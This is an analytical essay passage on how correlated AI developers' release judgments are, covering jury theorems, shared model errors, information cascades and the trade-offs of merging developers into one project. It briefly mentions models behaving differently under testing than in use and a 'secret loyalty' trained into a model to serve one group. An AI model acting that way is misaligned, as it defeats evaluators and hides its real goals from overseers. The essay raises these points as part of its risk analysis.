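Their second result is that even an unlimited number of jurors may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same limit applies to the rules that require a certain number of approvals. With independent errors, five approvals out of five multiplied the odds that a release was good by about 4,190. In the example with shared tests, if the tests are equally reliable for good and harmful releases, five approvals multiply the odds by only 8.9, and no number of approvals can multiply them by more than 9. If the expected harm is 100 times the expected benefit, the group should hold back even after a unanimous vote in favour.

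Running separate tests would help, but the errors might still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes doctors who each test the same patient for a virus. Something about the patient's body could make every test unreliable. Five laboratories testing the same AI model would have the same problem if the model behaved differently during tests than in ordinary use.

### The tension between independence and competence

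The votes in this example are independent once the tests are given, as Condorcet's theorem requires, but taking the tests as given undermines the theorem's other premise. Dietrich (2008) makes this argument in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*.

For a single release with a given set of test results, each developer's reading of the results depends only on private causes, such as which of its staff examined them and how carefully. The votes are then independent, but nobody knows whether the developers are competent on this release, because they are right 80 percent of the time if the tests are sound and 20 percent if the tests are misleading. Dietrich points out that finding out whether the tests are sound may be even harder than answering the original question.

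Across many releases, a developer is right about 74 percent of the time, so the competence premise holds. But when one developer is wrong, the tests are more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too, which violates independence. Dietrich's example of misleading evidence is an innocent defendant who shouts "I am guilty" in court to protect the real murderer. Judges who are right in most trials may nearly all be wrong in that one.

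Fortuna and Bertalanič found this pattern in AI models when they asked 15 models questions whose answers can only be estimated, repeating each question about 350 times per model. On any one question, a model's answers varied almost independently around that model's average answer. But that average was often far from the truth, so across all the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model to the same question had a correlation of about 0.91. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 percent. If the answers to each question had been right on average, the reduction would have been at least 74 percent.

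Dietrich and Spiekermann replace the competence premise with a weaker one. Voters may do worse than chance on some problems, provided they beat chance by any given amount at least as often as they fall short of it by that amount. If all voters are equally competent on each problem, and their votes are independent given the problem, larger groups are more reliable. But they don't approach certainty unless voters are better than chance on every problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their reliability approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. If the available evidence is helpful for 80 percent of releases, useless for 10 percent and misleading for 10 percent, even a very large panel of assessors would be right only 85 percent of the time.

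This supports having several assessors, but it also gives reason to expect less from adding more. A project that kept five teams but gave them all the same tests would soon reach the limit of what more teams could achieve. To raise that limit, it would need better tests, or a mix of tests that fail in different cases.

### Shared bias

For a single release, a shared bias is indistinguishable from common noise, because both move all five estimates by the same amount. Over many releases, common noise makes the developers too optimistic about some and too pessimistic about others, while a shared bias always moves their estimates in the same direction. The correlation ρ describes only the noise, so developers whose noise is independent can still all err in the same direction if they share a bias.

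Pooling still helps if the bias is smaller than the harm. With V* = −1, a bias of +0.5 and independent noise, one developer approves the harmful release 30.9 percent of the time, and five developers who average their estimates approve it 13.2 percent of the time. If the bias is larger than the harm, as with the faulty test in the earlier example, pooling makes the decision worse. The five developers then approve the release 91 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for one developer, whose own noise sometimes offsets the bias.

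This is compatible with Davis-Stober and colleagues' finding that even biased crowds usually do better than individuals, because they measure average squared error. In data on people predicting sports results, they found that the crowd was biased and not especially accurate but still better than a crowd member chosen at random. Pooling also helps the five developers with the faulty test by that measure, reducing their average squared error from 3.56 to 2.76. The pooled estimate is usually closer to −1 than a single estimate is, but it is also more often on the wrong side of zero, which matters more when deciding whether to release or hold back.

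A good record of past cases can be used to correct a constant bias, but not common noise. All 15 of Fortuna and Bertalanič's models gave estimates that were too high on average, although for five of them this could have been chance. Averaging across the models left the bias as large as before, whereas it would have shrunk independent biases nearly fourfold. Adjusting the estimates using questions with known answers removed the overall bias, but not the errors that varied from question to question. AI developers have few known answers to use for such an adjustment.

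### Copying earlier movers

Developers can also create correlation by following one another. If they all follow one opinion leader, the majority's judgment is no more accurate than the leader's. Suppose instead that developers B, C, D and E each adopt A's estimate half the time and otherwise form their own. The average correlation between pairs is then 0.35, and the five estimates together are about as informative as 2.1 independent ones.

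Copying can also begin without a recognised leader. An information cascade occurs when people who decide one after another start following earlier decisions instead of their own information. In the earlier jury setting, each private impression is right 75 percent of the time. Suppose each developer now announces a verdict after hearing the previous ones. If the first two both say that a release is safe, the third should agree even if its own impression is unfavourable, because two favourable impressions outweigh one unfavourable one. Later developers therefore learn nothing from its verdict about what it found. The fourth developer and everyone after it are in the same position as the third.

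If the first two developers disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next developer judges as if it were the first. With 15 developers, the majority verdict is wrong about 10 percent of the time, compared with 1.7 percent if they all reported their own impressions. A reader who assumed that five matching verdicts were independent would put the odds that they were right at 243 to 1, since each independent impression multiplies the odds by 3. If the last three developers only followed the first two, the odds are 9 to 1.

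The same copying can weaken the unilateralist's curse. Suppose the developers decide in turn whether to publish a model's weights, and each publishes unless the evidence, including the others' restraint, is against it. Once the first two have held back, every later developer does too, even if its own impression is favourable. A harmful release therefore goes ahead only if one of the first two favours it. This happens 44 percent of the time however many developers follow, compared with 76 percent when five developers each act on their own impression. But copying also makes the group miss 6 percent of good releases instead of 0.1 percent.

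Discussion can produce agreement in a similar way. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite experiments by Lorenz and others in which people who could see one another's predictions gave more similar answers, and the group could become less accurate. Discussion helps if it brings out evidence that only some members had, but it helps little if all members know the same things. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that after three rounds of debate among copies of one model, the spread of the answers had fallen by 93 percent, but the copies' shared error had hardly changed. Models that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much.

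## How independent AI developers' risk judgments are

Nobody appears to have directly measured ρ, the correlation between developers' errors. A researcher would need numerical estimates from several developers for the same releases, along with the true value of each release. Developers publish too little for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the safety policies of 12 developers, reports that none of them publish probability or severity scores for the risks they have identified. The true values are even harder to get, especially for models that developers held back.

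Forecasting questions that can be answered soon could partly fill the gap. For example, each developer could state the chance that outside testers will break a new model's safeguards within three months. After a few dozen releases, anyone could calculate how strongly the developers' errors on that question were correlated. For now, the evidence comes from AI models, programmers and expert panels, whose situations only partly resemble the developers'.

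### Errors that AI models share

AI models increasingly help to assess risk, so their errors can become developers' errors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, compares estimates by human experts and language models of how much AI helps attackers. Developers who each consult their own model may still get similar answers, which would make their judgments less independent.

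Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent at random.

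More accurate models shared more of their errors. In the first dataset, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong option about 74 percent of the time when both were wrong. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points, though it added 6.6 in the larger dataset. Developers that all use the best available models should expect fewer mistakes, but they should also expect the remaining mistakes to be similar.

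Shared errors also affect how models grade one another. A model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. A developer that uses one of its models to grade another on safety tests could therefore get results that are too favourable.

These percentages are not values of ρ. They show how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but not how often they are wrong on the same questions. Spiro does measure a correlation, using 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that already had answers. Each of three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave a probability for every event. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, which gives the average of 0.77 used earlier. By the formula for the effective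 number of estimates, the three models are worth

3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2 independent models

Spiro's own figure is about 1.3. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes" answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

The models were old by 2026, and the questions covered subjects such as geopolitics, health and economics rather than the risks of releasing a model. Scoring forecasts against outcomes also raises the correlation. Suppose an event has a 50 percent chance of happening, and three forecasters put it at 40, 50 and 60 percent. If the event happens, all three forecasts count as too low, and if it doesn't, all three count as too high. Their errors look highly correlated even though one forecast was exactly right and the other two were off by 10 points in opposite directions.

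The Metaculus community's forecasts allow a rough correction. Their average squared error on these questions was 0.084, compared with about 0.175 for the models. If all of the community's error was luck of this kind, removing the same amount from the models' errors would lower their correlation to about 0.5, and the three models would be worth about 1.5 independent ones. Some of the community's error was presumably misjudgment, so the correlation between the models' misjudgments was probably between 0.5 and 0.77.

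Newer models have given results in the same range. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better, using pairs where a reference label already marked the better one. Accuracy on this task doesn't depend on luck about future events.

| | 400 general pairs | 300 safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one model | 92% | 71% |
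| Accuracy of a majority vote | 93% | 68% |
| Error correlation | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Effective number of models | 1.4 | 1.4 |

On the safety pairs, the vote was slightly less accurate than the average model. Using models from different companies didn't make the errors more independent. Among six leading models, the errors of pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42 on the general questions, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

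Adding weaker models helped more. The errors of a leading model and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07 on the general pairs. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to the six leading ones, the accuracy of a majority vote on the safety pairs rose from 67 to 71 percent. The small models were individually a little less accurate but made different mistakes.

Some of the measured correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels. When a label is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10 percent of the labels hardly changed the correlation among small models, but those models were wrong more than a third of the time. Bad labels would have a larger effect on the correlation among models that are wrong only 8 percent of the time.

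### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Language models learn from much of the same text, so their shared errors are weak evidence about separate teams of people. An experiment with human programmers is closer to the developers' situation in this respect. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested a method for making software safer, in which several people write the same program separately and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. The reliability expected from this method depends on the programs failing independently.

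Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar signals justified launching an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification, and their instructors told them not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was correct more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, this would have happened about 126 times.

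Voting would still have helped much. A single program failed 702 times on average. Based on the counts of joint failures, at least two of three randomly chosen programs would fail on the same case about 37 times, compared with about once if failures were independent. A vote among three would therefore have reduced failures by a factor of 19, instead of more than 600. No more than eight programs failed on any one case, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time.

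The experiment also shows that a low correlation can be misleading when failures are rare. In the cross-university pair with the most joint failures, one program failed 2,297 times and the other 936 times, and they failed together on 325 cases. The correlation between their failures was only 0.22, but if the failures had been independent, only about two joint failures would have been expected. If developers rarely miss a serious danger, a correlation that seems harmless could still make it far more likely that they miss the same one.

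About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The specification did not cause these mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault occurred at both universities, so the student programmers had not simply learned the errors from the same teachers.

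The programs were small and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says they described it inaccurately. AI developers' errors could be more alike than the students' errors, because developers read one another's research and hire one another's staff. But they could also be less alike, because each developer has to decide which dangers to look for, while the students all had the same precisely defined problem.

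### Methods, testers and staff

Developers have chosen to look for similar dangers in similar ways. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that nine of the 12 developers monitored only two to four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nearly all of them scored zero for efforts to find new kinds of risk. These scores date from 2025, and some developers have since revised their policies, but most of the 12 could have missed the same danger if it fell outside the usual areas.

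In 2025, OpenAI and Google both added safeguards to new models as a precaution. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5 as highly capable despite a lack of definitive evidence, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk. The companies could have made similar decisions because they used similar methods, but their models may also have had similar abilities, in which case both companies may have been right.

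Thresholds can also bias developers' estimates in the same direction. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies have an incentive to produce low estimates if high ones would block a release. It suggests that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use more varied, outside assessors. It also notes that governments have intelligence about malicious actors that companies lack. Any error caused by that gap would probably affect all five developers in the example.

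Sharing outside testers can also lead developers to make the same errors. British government testers examined both OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and Anthropic's Fable 5, so if they overlooked a type of attack, that could have affected both companies' judgments.

Staff who move between AI companies bring knowledge with them, along with assumptions about which dangers matter. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, joined Anthropic in 2024. But when people change employers because they disagree about safety, views within each company may become more uniform and the companies may become less alike. The moves alone don't show whether the companies' views become more or less similar overall.

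People can judge risk differently even when they have the same evidence. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, experts estimated how much a model's ability to solve particular test problems would help real attackers. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. This is probably partly because no one understands well what success on a difficult test means for a real attack. Developers that ran the same test could disagree for the same reason.

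### How far experts disagree

Experts' estimates of the overall danger from AI differ greatly. In the table, superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting near-term events. The studies did not ask identical questions, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

| Group | Outcome caused by AI | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
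| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| People concerned about AI risk | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| People sceptical of AI risk | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power | Median 5%; middle 90% of answers from 0 to 70% |
| 241 AI models, November 2026 | Extinction or similar loss of power | Median 10%; middle 90% of answers from 3.5 to 15.8% |

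The 2022 figures, summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), come from a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that their beliefs barely converged. The concerned and sceptical groups, 22 people in total, spent eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. The two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

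*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a larger exercise, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw the others' ratings and reasons and could revise their own. Those who rated the risk from dangerous AI capabilities gave, on average, a 21.5 percent chance that it would cause a catastrophe (such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years. But here too, Saeri and colleagues report that experts still "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are. They disagreed more about risks without a historical record, including dangerous capabilities and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend).

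Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of experts that ended in June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Developers deciding about a finished model can test what it does now, so they may disagree less than these figures suggest.

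Experts and superforecasters were much closer on a smaller harm, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Their median estimates were 62 and 70 percent, respectively. But two groups can have similar medians even if their members disagree widely.

AI models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the question the researchers had answered in 2023. The models' answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers, and newer models' answers varied less than older models' did. Kauk does not treat the answers as independent judgments, partly because 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasters. A developer that asked several models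 for a second opinion on AI risk might get several versions of the same published estimates.

### Why disagreement does not establish independence

A wide spread of opinion reveals the errors that differ between assessors, but not any error they share, which moves all their estimates equally. Over many questions, if the group has no lasting bias,

ρ = 1 − (variance between assessors ÷ average squared error)

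When the variance between assessors is 1, the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.2 if their average squared error is 1.25 and 0.8 if it is 5. The assessors disagree equally in both cases, so we can't tell which case applies without knowing the true answers.

The answers that Kauk compares illustrate the problem. The researchers' mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 16.2 percent, and the models' was 10.2 percent. One question isn't enough to estimate ρ, but if we assume a true probability, we can calculate how much of each group's average squared error its members share.

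| Assumed true probability | Shared part of researchers' error | Shared part of models' error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 80% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 99% |

If the true probability is 50 percent, the researchers share most of their error, even though their answers vary widely. If it is 10 percent, the models agree mainly because they are right.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely but shared an error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. But both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. Language models did much better than forecasters had expected on tests such as MATH and MMLU, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's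 *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), every model tested tended to predict that scientific advances would happen later than they did. The median error ranged from four months for one model to more than two years for another. Developers could likewise disagree about when a dangerous ability will appear, yet all expect it later than it arrives and be unprepared.

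Disagreement can also come from lasting differences in outlook. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between individuals and the rest to each individual's own uncertainty. This doesn't show whether the same people are consistently optimistic. But the concerned and sceptical groups were still far apart after eight weeks, which suggests that some differences are stable.

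A correlation calculated across many releases ignores such differences. If one developer's estimate is always 1 higher than another's, their errors have a correlation of 1, even though the estimates never match. For the harmful release with V* = −1, suppose the five developers have identical noise, but their outlooks add −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1 to their estimates. If they decided by the mean of their estimates, they would approve the release 15.9 percent of the time, as often as a single unbiased developer would. If any one of them could act alone, the release would go ahead 50 percent of the time, because the most optimistic developer would approve it whenever the noise was positive. The unilateralist's curse can therefore persist even when ρ is 1, and the same developer would be the first to favour release every time.

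## What changes when one project decides

The simplest merger would put the five developers under one head who makes every release decision. This would work like Bostrom and colleagues' "tallest decides" rule, under which the tallest person decides for the group. The rule removes the group's lean toward action but leaves the decider's own errors uncorrected.

Bostrom and colleagues set their thresholds using a model in which true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. In that model, someone who always knew the true value would gain 0.40 per step on average. Five agents who each act on any positive estimate gain 0.21. The gain rises to 0.28 if the tallest agent decides alone, and to 0.36 if the group follows the mean of its five estimates. Putting one person in charge therefore achieves a little under half of the improvement over 0.21 that pooling would.

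With only two developers, merging would gain nothing in this setting. Two agents acting separately also average 0.28, because the good steps a second agent adds exactly offset the harmful ones. This depends on good and harmful steps being equally common.

### How biased the project would have to be

A single project could still do as badly as five rivals if it were optimistic enough. Let b be its bias. It approves a harmful release with probability 1 − F(−V* − b), while five unbiased, independent rivals release it with probability 1 − F(−V*)^5. The two are equal when

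F(−V* − b) = F(−V*)^5

For V* = −1, the right-hand side is 0.422. F equals 0.422 at −0.2, so b is 1.2.

| True value of the release | Five rivals | One unbiased project | Bias at which the project does as badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 84.2% | 30.9% | 1.50 |
| −1 | 57.8% | 15.9% | 1.20 |
| −2 | 10.9% | 2.3% | 0.77 |
| −3 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.53 |

A bias of 1.2 is large, bigger than a typical error. Inaccuracy alone could not have the same effect at V* = −1, because an unbiased project approves a harmful release less than half the time, however poor its estimates are. But the break-even bias is smaller for the most harmful releases. It is also smaller if the rivals' errors are correlated, because the rivals then do less badly. At V* = −1, it falls to 0.78 if the correlation is 0.5 and to 0.52 if the correlation is 0.77.

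The comparison changes again if the rivals share the project's bias. If all five were also too optimistic by 1.2, they would release the harmful model 98.7 percent of the time. If they shared a bias of 0.5, a release worth −1 would look to them like one worth −0.5, and the project would need a bias of 2.0 to release it as often. So only the optimism that the merger adds is an argument against merging, not optimism that the whole industry shares.

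A consolidated project could introduce a bias toward optimism through its choice of head. A government might appoint someone who believes strongly in the project's mission, or the chief executive of the leading company, which may be ahead partly because it worried less. Suppose half of each developer's error variance comes from a lasting outlook, and the person with the most optimistic outlook of the five takes charge. The project would approve the release worth −1 about 41 percent of the time, compared with 15.9 percent under a head chosen at random. That one appointment would affect every later decision, whereas with separate developers the most optimistic judgment can come from a different developer for each release.

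A project could also be too cautious, for instance because officials expect more blame for a disaster than credit for a useful product. With a bias of −1.2, it would approve the harmful release only 1.4 percent of the time but reject 58 percent of releases worth +1.

### Why one project might judge better

The comparison so far has assumed that the project's estimate is no more accurate than any one developer's. Supporters of consolidation can reasonably expect it to be more accurate, because the project would have more time and more evidence.

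*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when three labs race with a 4.1 percent chance when one rule sets the pace for all of them. The 75 percent figure is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the contrast matters more than the levels. The gap has two causes in the model. The commercial contest accounts for 65 percent of it, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. The rest arises because each lab bears only part of the harm that its speed adds. A project that owned all three labs would have no contest to win and would bear all of the labs' losses.

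A single project would also be slower to deploy in Tan's model. In the earlier example, two racing developers will deploy once the prize is worth more than 12.5, although together they expect to gain only if it is worth more than 62.5. A project that merged them would deploy only above 62.5. But it would still count only its own members' losses. If a catastrophe also did 1,000 units of harm to everyone else, deployment would be worthwhile for the world only if the prize were worth more than 312.5.

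More time would probably improve the risk judgment itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much safety research is risk evaluation, including tracking how capable AI is and how much capability existing safety methods can handle. Racing reduces safety research, including this work, and leaves less safety progress at every level of capability. Developers in a hurry would then make larger errors in judging risk and also have a stronger motive to release.

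A merger would make it possible to slow down but would not ensure it. It could also speed up development, because the project would combine the labs' computing power. The formula for arrival times in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* implies that three equal labs that merged and kept half of their combined computing power on capability research would finish the takeoff period in about 12.5 months, compared with 18 if they raced separately. Forethought expects a similar speed-up, though bureaucracy and reduced innovation might offset it. Forethought also says that pausing could be politically harder for a project founded to beat China, even with a larger lead.

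The case for shared evidence is stronger. Suppose a dangerous behaviour appears once in every 500 test runs, and each of five developers does 200 runs. Each has a 33 percent chance of seeing it. A project with all 1,000 runs has an 86 percent chance, and could notice that two incidents in different laboratories had the same cause. Companies could get much of this benefit without merging by publishing their test results, but they have commercial and security reasons not to publish them.

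The extra evidence helps more when errors come from limited tests than when they come from how people interpret the results. If all the error comes from limited tests with independent errors, the project would approve the release worth −1 only 1.3 percent of the time, the same rate as separate developers who shared their results. If half of the error variance comes from interpretation instead, a project with one interpretation would still approve it 9.8 percent of the time. More data would not average out the interpretation error, because only one group would be interpreting the data.

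### Fewer people able to check

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. One reason is that its mistakes might be harder for others to find.

Rival developers have the expertise to examine one another's models and a commercial reason to expose faults. According to Forethought, competition can encourage them to do so, and to publish safety research to look more responsible. If each of four rivals has an independent 30 percent chance of finding a hidden flaw in a fifth company's model, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one of them will find it. The same formula underlies the unilateralist's curse, but here it helps that only one party needs to succeed.

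After a merger, the same experts would work for the organisation that built the model they were examining. Forethought's most serious example is a secret loyalty, in which someone trains a model to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Forethought thinks it would probably be easier for a single project to install one undetected, because fewer independent people would have the skill to expose it. The project could promise transparency, but Forethought notes that this promise would be easier to abandon because it would be a policy choice, not something the project needed to survive competition.

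The 76 percent figure makes this loss look larger than it is. Rivals that use similar tests would tend to miss the same flaws, and they have a motive to exaggerate the ones they find. They also usually get access to a model only once it is on sale, which is soon enough to correct a hosted model but too late to correct one whose weights have been published. If companies keep their best models for internal use, rivals will not be able to test them, whether or not anyone merges.

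### Leaders who choose their colleagues

A merger would also change who selects the people making the judgments. *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1991) models organisations whose head appoints the other managers and the next head. In the model, good managers choose well more often than bad ones, but both sometimes choose badly.

Suppose a good head picks a good person 80 percent of the time and a bad head 40 percent. In the long run, two thirds of managers are good, however many organisations there are. The table compares five companies with one decision-maker each and one project with five managers.

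| | Five companies | One project |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of good managers | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| All five are good | 13% | 22% |
| All five are bad | 0.4% | 2.6% |

Centralised selection makes very good and very bad results more likely because one person's skill affects every appointment. Sah and Stiglitz concluded in 1985 that, if average output were the same, any risk-averse society would prefer separate organisations. Risk aversion is natural when an AI release is irreversible.

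But the result counts against a merger only if good leaders can make up for bad ones, which they can't do when any developer can act alone. At least one of the five companies has a bad leader 87 percent of the time, and that leader can release the model whatever the others think. A single project has a bad leader 33 percent of the time. Centralised selection is therefore a weaker objection to a merger if the five companies would otherwise act freely than if they could outvote or restrain one another.

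Bad leadership can also last. In the example, a bad head chooses another bad head 60 percent of the time, so a run of bad heads lasts 2.5 terms on average. Sah and Stiglitz suspected that markets correct such mistakes better, because badly run firms go bankrupt. Bankruptcy is a less reassuring check for AI safety, since a company can misjudge risks to the public for years and remain profitable.

A merged project could keep five independent divisions, but they would be equivalent to separate companies only if its head were firmly committed to never intervening. Sah and Stiglitz anticipated the argument that a project organised this way need not do worse than separate companies, and thought it misleading. A head who has the right to intervene also has a duty to do so when things go wrong, and must gather information for that purpose.

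### Warnings that do not reach the decision

The technical staff working with a model are usually the first to notice a danger, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, but they seldom make the final decision. If warnings have to pass through four levels of management, and each level passes on 80 percent of those it receives, only 41 percent reach the top. Even a careful and unbiased head of the project could then decide on incomplete evidence.

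Staff and leadership at large AI companies already seem to disagree about risk. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes many employees who no longer believe that their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees at several companies felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and some feared that executives would put profits first.

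The report doesn't establish that warnings went unheard. Its sources are anonymous, and staff who talk to journalists may be unusually worried. Executives at both companies have spoken publicly about the same dangers, and they may have heard the staff's concerns but weighed them differently. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

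A merger would affect this gap in several ways. It might reduce the commercial pressure that the employees fear. It would also make a successful warning more effective, because persuading the project's head would stop the release everywhere, while persuading one of five chief executives leaves the other four free to act. But an employee whose warning was ignored would have fewer other people to warn. An engineer whose company ignores a danger can now join a competitor and repeat the argument there. If the government ran the project, secrecy rules might also prevent staff from speaking to a reporter.

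### When one project keeps asking

A single project can review the same release more than once. An approval usually ends the process because the model is released, but after a rejection somebody can ask for another review. If each review has an independent error, the formula for the unilateralist's curse applies, with reviews in place of developers. Over two years of quarterly reviews, the project would then have a 75 percent chance of approving a release worth −1.

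Reviews by the same staff would share many of their errors, which slows the effect but, as with correlated developers, does not stop it.

Keeping the earlier evidence makes a much larger difference, because the danger comes mainly from ignoring past results at each new review. If each review produces new, independent evidence and the project decides by the average of all its evidence so far, the chance that this average ever becomes positive is only about 20 percent, even with unlimited reviews. An early favourable error can still mislead the project, but a later one has to outweigh all the unfavourable results before it.

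Some repeat reviews are justified because the release has changed, as it had when Anthropic added safeguards before its June 2026 release. A review held only because the project rejected the release last time doesn't have that justification. But a team that wants approval can nearly always point to some improvement, so the project would have to judge whether it was large enough to justify another review.

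Even with a single review, approved releases tend to turn out worse than estimated. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the overvaluation that occurs whenever someone chooses an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. A similar overvaluation occurs with a threshold of zero. If true values and errors have the same spread, and good and harmful releases are equally common, the releases a project approves will have an average estimate of 1.13 but an average true value of 0.56.

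Choosing among several options causes a related error, the optimizer's curse, because the option that looks best is often one whose estimate is too high. In an example reproduced on the EA Forum, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85. The error shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first calculated. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports that when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.54, not the 0.22 in their original article.

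A merged project could easily have several chances to be too optimistic, even though it is the only decider. Suppose it inherits a candidate model from each of the five developers, all five are worth −1, and it makes independent errors in judging them. If it releases the best-looking candidate whenever its estimate for that candidate is positive, it will release a harmful model 57.8 percent of the time. If it used the same tests on every candidate, its errors would be correlated and the figure would be lower.

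The standard correction moves each estimate toward the typical value for such options. If candidates are worth −1 on average, and their true values vary as much as the errors do, the project should approve only candidates with estimates above +1. The chance of releasing one of the five harmful models then falls to 10.9 percent. But the project would need to know this typical value, and a developer of new technology has few past cases to learn from.

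### When the merger is only partial

These comparisons all assume that nobody outside the project can act. A merger within one country would still leave developers in other countries able to act. Suppose five American and three Chinese developers can each publish the weights of equally capable models, publication is worth −1, and the developers' errors in judging that value are independent.

| Arrangement | Parties able to act | Probability of a harmful release |
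|---|---|---|
| No merger | 8 | 74.9% |
| The American developers merge | 4 | 49.9% |
| Each country merges its own developers | 2 | 29.2% |
| All eight merge | 1 | 15.9% |

The American merger removes four of the eight parties but lowers the probability of the harm by only a third. The two later mergers remove fewer parties but lower the probability more for each party removed. If one of the Chinese companies already intended to publish its weights for commercial reasons, the American merger would not prevent the harm.

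The same limit applies to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that when one lab adopts the slower pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone. A national project that slowed down would have the same difficulty with foreign rivals. Forethought thinks merging American developers might also prompt China to merge its own, speed up, and try harder to steal models. It finds the overall effect on the race between the two countries unclear.

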